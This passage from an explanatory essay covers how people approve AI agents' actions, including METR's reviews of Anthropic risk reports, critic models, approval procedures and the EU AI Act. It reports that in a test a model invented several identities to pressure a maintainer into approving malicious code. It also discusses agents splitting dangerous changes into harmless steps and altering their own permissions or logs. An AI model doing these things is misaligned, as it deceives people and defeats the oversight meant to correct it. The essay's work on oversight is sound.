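METR wrote that readers therefore had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. Mowshowitz suspects that the published figures are only the part of the case METR was allowed to make and that the hidden evidence is stronger. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses how uncertain the published part is, since the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Readers can't decide between these two views without the redacted evidence.

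METR's other reviews had different terms. For a summary of its tests of the model Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A company can more easily let critics publish freely when they have seen little secret material. METR does not object to every redaction. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the redactions in that earlier report justified on balance.

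Reviewers' personal interests can also affect their independence. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could cause it to lose future access. A critic who needs the author's permission for the next review has a reason to soften the current one, even if nobody asks them to.

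In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February report, which had argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. METR agreed, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since. The report relied on a staff survey with few respondents and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. This may be METR's most useful criticism, because an approver who gets one like it can approve the proposal and still learn that the author's argument is unreliable, which should affect how she reads the next one.

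### What a useful counter-memo needs

These cases suggest that the critic needs access to the underlying evidence, independence from the author, and a duty to find the strongest objection, and that someone must answer that objection on the record.

**Access.** METR found the gap between "less than two" and 1.97 only because it had the private report. A critic who reads only an agent's rationale can find contradictions in it, but can't discover a database the agent never mentioned. For a proposed deletion, the critic needs read-only access to the live system. It should also be able to ask questions, as METR did for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), when Anthropic answered more than two dozen. METR could not show the public much of its evidence, but a critic inside a company can usually attach the log or the list of resources so that the approver can check its claims.

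**Independence.** The author should not choose the critic, edit the memo or decide which questions are off limits. Team B shows that an independent critic can still be biased, so an organisation also needs the critic's record, including how often it objects to sound proposals and whether its mistakes lean one way. If the critics are AI agents, the organisation may even have to check that they are separate, because an approver could mistake one agent using several identities for several people who agree. Bot Mutiny summarises a case in which, according to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 invented several identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. This happened during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which has found no evidence of harm outside the test.

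An appointed critic should be required to find the strongest objection to a proposal. Otherwise it can meet its obligation by pointing out something trivial, such as inconsistent column names, and a weak objection may leave the approver more confident than no objection would. But approvers soon ignore a critic that has to object to everything. The memo can avoid both problems by giving the best argument against approval and stating separately whether the critic would refuse. For a sound proposal, it might describe a small chance that a backup is out of date and then recommend approval. The memo should also list what the critic checked, so that the approver can spot gaps.

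The tax agency must reply to its advocate, and requiring an approver to record a reply to the counter-memo would likewise stop her from skipping it. Her answer can be a sentence, such as "the backup ran at 09:00 and I restored a test copy". Someone other than the agent should write it, or the approver will again be reading the agent's account of why the objection doesn't matter. After six months, an organisation could use these records to check whether the critic missed the problems behind damaging actions, or raised them and the approver dismissed them. Missed problems call for a better critic, while dismissed objections are a possible sign of approver capture, particularly if she would have accepted them when she started.

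I know of no experiment that has tested all four conditions together.

### When author and critic share a model

The easiest critic to appoint is a second copy of the model that wrote the proposal. The copy has no memory of writing the proposal and no task to finish, so it may not have some of the author's incentives. But it has the same training and probably many of the same mistaken beliefs.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used test results from more than 350 models to measure how often they make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same design had more similar errors. But large and accurate models also tended to share errors across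 developers, so using a critic from a different developer only partly solves the problem of shared errors.

Another study, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in ability. It also found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models improved. Both studies used tests with known answers and models that are now more than a year old, and neither measured whether a critic misses the dangerous part of a proposed action.

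Models miss some errors in their own work that they would correct in someone else's. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Ken Tsui placed identical errors either in a model's own earlier output or in a message from the user. Across 14 models, the correction rate averaged 64.5% lower when the error appeared to be the model's own. A separate copy of the model that receives the proposal as someone else's work should avoid much of this problem, but it can't catch an error that comes from a false belief they share, such as a wrong idea of what a command deletes.

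Tests with planted flaws can hide this difference. Suppose 40 of an agent's 100 unsound proposals contain careless slips and 60 follow from mistaken beliefs built into the model. A copy of the same model catches 90% of the slips but only 20% of the errors from mistaken beliefs. A less capable critic from another developer catches 70% of both kinds.

| Cause of the flaw | Unsound proposals | Caught by the same model | Caught by the other model |
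|---|---|---|---|
| Careless slip | 40 | 36 | 28 |
| Mistaken belief | 60 | 12 | 42 |
| Total | 100 | 48 | 70 |

These invented numbers illustrate a real problem. People who plant flaws tend to insert slips, because slips are easy to make and score. On such a test the copy would score 90% and the other model 70%, and the organisation would choose the wrong critic. A fairer test would use proposals containing the agent's own errors that people discovered only later, from damage or from checks against the live system.

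## An approval procedure built from the evidence

A counter-memo gives an approver a second account of a proposal. An organisation can also change who does the checking, what they see first, and whether anyone checks their work. The strongest field trial of such a reform dealt with factory pollution in Gujarat, India.

### Auditors the factory did not choose

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The plant chose and paid the auditor, often for less than it would have cost to take the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with the state regulator. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules:

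- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, compared with the 24,000 or so that other plants reported paying.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the repeat measurements.

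Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. In repeat measurements, 59% of the plants were above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants released cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimated fall, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the plants that improved most had been far above it.

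The trial introduced the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, a plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor, and without random assignment, auditors would still gain business from a reputation for leniency. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution under the new ones, so the improvement did not come just from hiring more honest firms.

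Many of the auditors in Gujarat probably knew their figures were false, since some seem never to have taken readings. A captured approver believes in her decisions, so paying her for accuracy might achieve less. Repeat measurement should work better on her, because it exposes sincere mistakes as well as deliberate falsehoods. Random assignment can also stop someone who wants an agent's task finished from choosing a lenient approver. Some Utah police officers made a similar choice by waiting for a favourable judge.

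### Judging before reading the rationale

An approver can record her own view before she sees the agent's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting advice. For each photo of a meal, 199 participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others either decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

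When the AI was wrong, people chose the ingredient it named 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, compared with 48% for the three other designs combined. On these meals, people chose the right ingredient 27% of the time with the three designs and 8% with immediate advice, but 49% without AI. The three designs did not differ significantly from each other, so deciding first may work no better than waiting half a minute. Over all the meals, people were about as accurate with the three designs as with immediate advice.

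Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists' final estimates fell about halfway between their own independent assessments and the AI's advice, whether or not the advice was better. They seemed to move further toward the advice under time pressure. So an expert's own view won't stop her from moving toward the advice, but if she has recorded that view, her organisation can measure how far she moves.

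In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions that people answered after reading an AI's plan and draft. The 214 participants reviewed several writing tasks, some with planted errors. Those who answered questions about the plan's assumptions accepted faulty work least often, but the difference was significant only in comparison with people who answered "what if" questions, not with people who answered none. In an adjusted analysis, the assumption questions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, although people who answered them accepted faulty work most often, so approvers' opinions of a safeguard are a poor basis for choosing one.

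The form for a first judgement should offer "I don't know" as an answer. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgement about 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%. An approver who reads the AI's rationale first may never notice that she can't judge the change.

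Before she gives that first judgement, she needs direct evidence, such as the diff or a list of what a command will delete. In the meal experiment, the people who decided first saw the photo before any advice, but the experiment can't separate the effect of that order from the effect of committing to an answer. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task. A count of affected records that an approver can read at a glance should therefore help more than an explanation she has to investigate.

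In the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, reviewers felt lost when a summary gave them no sense of the agent's overall process. Showing the rationale later still gives them that context. Reviewers' ideas of a correct result also tended to shift as the agent worked, which is a reason to write down the requirements before the agent starts.

### Rotation and random re-examination

Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, to limit fatigue and dependence on the agent. The audits in Gujarat are a reason for caution about this proposal. The old rules there barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but each new auditor still depended on the plant for payment, and false reports were common.

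Rotating approvers could fail in a similar way. An approver who moves to another team may read rationales from the same AI model while knowing less about the system the agent is changing, which would make her depend on the agent even more. Regular periods of unassisted review look more promising, because she stays with a system she knows and her organisation can see how she judges changes without the agent's help.

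Random re-examination means that a second person reviews a sample of past decisions. The repeat measurements in Gujarat are a good model because the engineers measured the pollution again instead of rereading the auditor's report. The second reviewer should likewise start from the evidence, without seeing the rationale or the first approver's decision. The sample should include refusals so that the organisation can find out how often its approvers block sound work.

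A small sample will contain few mistakes if mistakes are rare. Suppose a company approves 1,000 requests a month, 1% of them wrongly, and re-examines 50 at random. The chance that those 50 include at least one mistaken approval is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Re-examining a larger share of the riskiest approvals would make better use of the reviewers' time.

### Planted cases

An organisation can learn more about how well its approvers detect bad requests by planting some, as Anthropic did when it put a dangerous command among its testers' permission prompts. The software must block the planted action even if the approver accepts it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing a planted request could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining for the approver.

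Suppose approvers catch 14 of 100 planted cases. The margin of error for a 95% interval is approximately

1.96 × √(0.14 × 0.86 / 100) = 0.068,

or about 7 percentage points. The true detection rate therefore probably lies between 7% and 21%. Halving the margin would take about 400 cases.

This calculation treats every case as independent. If five approvers judge 20 cases each, the estimate is less precise, because one careless approver affects 20 results. With a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same approver, the margin of error grows from 7 points to about 12.

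A smaller team can still detect a severe problem. The formula above is unreliable for small samples, but an exact calculation gives these intervals:

| Planted cases caught | 95% interval for the true detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 20 | 3% to 38% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |

A team that misses all ten cases has good evidence that it catches fewer than half of such problems. Tracking drift takes many more cases. An organisation would need about 90 in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in its catch rate from 50% to 30%. A small team may learn more by asking the approver, after each miss, whether she overlooked the problem or saw it and approved anyway.

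Planted cases have their own risks. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring approvers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. An approver whose bonus depended on catching planted cases could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so the score should also penalize refusals of sound requests.

### One request from start to finish

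In an invented example, a company asks its agent to move customer records to a new database. The agent requests approval to run a script it has written, which copies the records and then deletes the old table. A program that reads the script but not the agent's description detects the deletion and selects the full procedure. The program then randomly assigns the request to a qualified engineer who has no stake in finishing the migration.

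**Evidence sheet.** The program fills in a fixed form from the live system.

| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| What the user asked for | "Move our customers to the new database" |
| Records in the old table | 48,200 |
| Records the script will copy | 47,050 |
| Records the script will delete | 48,200 |
| Latest backup | 02:00 today, never restored as a test |
| Other programs using the old table | Invoicing, refunds |

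For her first judgement, the engineer chooses "refuse" from a list that also offers "approve" and "I don't know". She puts her confidence at 70% and writes in one sentence that the script will delete 1,150 records it does not copy.

**Rationale.** The engineer now sees the agent's explanation that the 1,150 records are duplicates from an old import, that the script passed every test on a copy of the data, and that deleting the old table will prevent confusion. She finds this convincing, but if she had read it first, she might not have thought about the 1,150 records.

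**Counter-memo.** A critic from a different developer has read-only access to both databases. It reports that 1,088 of the skipped records are duplicates, but the other 62 belong to customers who appear nowhere else. It attaches the list, notes that it did not test the backup, and recommends refusal.

The engineer checks several of the 62 customers herself and refuses the request. She asks for one new request to copy all the distinct customers and another, later, to delete the old table. She does not approve the original request on the condition that it be fixed, because such a condition can get lost, as it did at Bashi AI. She records her answer to the critic's objection. The agent submits a corrected script, and she approves it after the sheet shows 47,112 records to copy.

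Two weeks later, a colleague compares the two databases without reading the rationale or the engineer's decision. All the copied records match, but the refund program is still writing to the old table, so 14 new refunds are missing from the new one. The evidence sheet had listed that program, but the agent, the critic and the engineer all ignored it. The company loses nothing because the old table still exists. The colleague adds a similar case to the collection of planted requests.

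The evidence for these steps varies. A step is marked "untested" if none of the studies described so far tried it, though trials in other fields may exist.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of the approver | Tested only with people, as part of the package in Gujarat |
| Evidence before explanation | Tested with AI, but only in combination with a first judgement |
| First judgement before the rationale | Tested with AI, with mixed results |
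| Counter-memo | Tested with AI in related forms, such as debates and critiques of code |
| Recorded reply to the objection | Untested |
| Later check by fresh measurement | Tested only with people, as part of the package in Gujarat |
| Planted cases | Tested with AI as a way of measuring detection, untested as a way of improving it |
| Rotation or periods of unassisted review | Untested |

The complete procedure is also untested. In Ballou's study of auditors, the review notes and the memory aid interfered with each other, and the parts of this procedure could do the same.

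### Which requests are worth the cost

If the procedure takes an approver 25 minutes per request and a team's agents make 1,000 requests a week, applying it to every request would take about 417 hours a week, the full working time of more than ten people. Applying it to only the ten riskiest requests would take about four hours.

A rough calculation can show which requests justify this procedure. Suppose 1% of a certain type of request are unsound, and the procedure stops an additional 20% of those. It prevents one false approval in every 500 requests and takes about 208 hours of work to do so. Ignoring wrongful refusals, it is worthwhile only if an average mistake would do more harm than the loss of about five weeks of one person's work. Losing a customer database could easily do that much harm, but a mistake in a draft rarely would.

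The full procedure therefore suits actions that are hard to undo or that harm people outside the team, such as deleting live data, exposing private records or moving money. It also suits changes to the agent's own permissions or activity logs, because these could weaken every later check. A program should decide which requests go through the procedure based on what the requested actions do. It should assess related actions together, since an agent could split a dangerous change into several harmless-looking steps.

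Most other requests should not interrupt anyone. An organisation can allow safe actions in advance, block forbidden ones automatically, and let the agent work on a copy of the data. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest grouping related changes into a single review. With fewer trivial prompts, approvers should have more attention left for serious ones.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026), which proposes a review procedure for accountants, warns that compulsory checks can use up scarce time, become a formality, or make people more attached to a mistaken first view. Asking the approver for one sentence on what looks wrong may reduce these risks. Writing a long justification would take her attention away from the evidence and, as Koonce's experiment with auditors suggests, might make her more inclined to approve.

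An organisation could test whether the critic has become a formality by leaving the counter-memo out of a random half of its planted cases. With about 100 cases in each half, it could reliably detect a difference of around 20 percentage points. It might miss a smaller benefit, so failing to detect a difference would not prove that the memo was useless.

Delay can also do harm, for example when an agent proposes a repair during a service failure. An emergency route could let the approver decide from the evidence sheet alone, followed by an independent check within a day. The organisation would have to count how often people use this route, because an approver under deadline pressure may start to treat every request as an emergency.

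### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used in sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal justice, as well as certain safety components of products. A coding agent that moves customer records would usually fall outside this category.

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the company that supplies a system to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output, interpret that output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

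These requirements do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them because the technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their area of use, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered through product safety law. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. If a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers (the organisations that use it) must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

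Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not say how to make overseers aware of over-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will just display a notice. Experiments on warnings give mixed results, so a notice may achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law should instead require measures that reduce over-reliance, and that future technical standards should refer to current research on it. They also warn that overseers could overcorrect and reject sound output.

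The provider must enable overseers to stay aware of over-reliance, but the deployer controls much of what causes it, including workload and training. A provider could build a screen that makes overseers record a judgement before they see the system's explanation, but a deployer could defeat its purpose by giving each overseer hundreds of cases a day. Article 14 does not specify whether to use such a screen, who writes the explanation, or whether anyone prepares a case against approval.

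Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer relied too much on a system often requires knowing the right decision, and many decisions have no known right answer. Planted cases would provide known answers for part of the work, but Article 14 does not explicitly require them.
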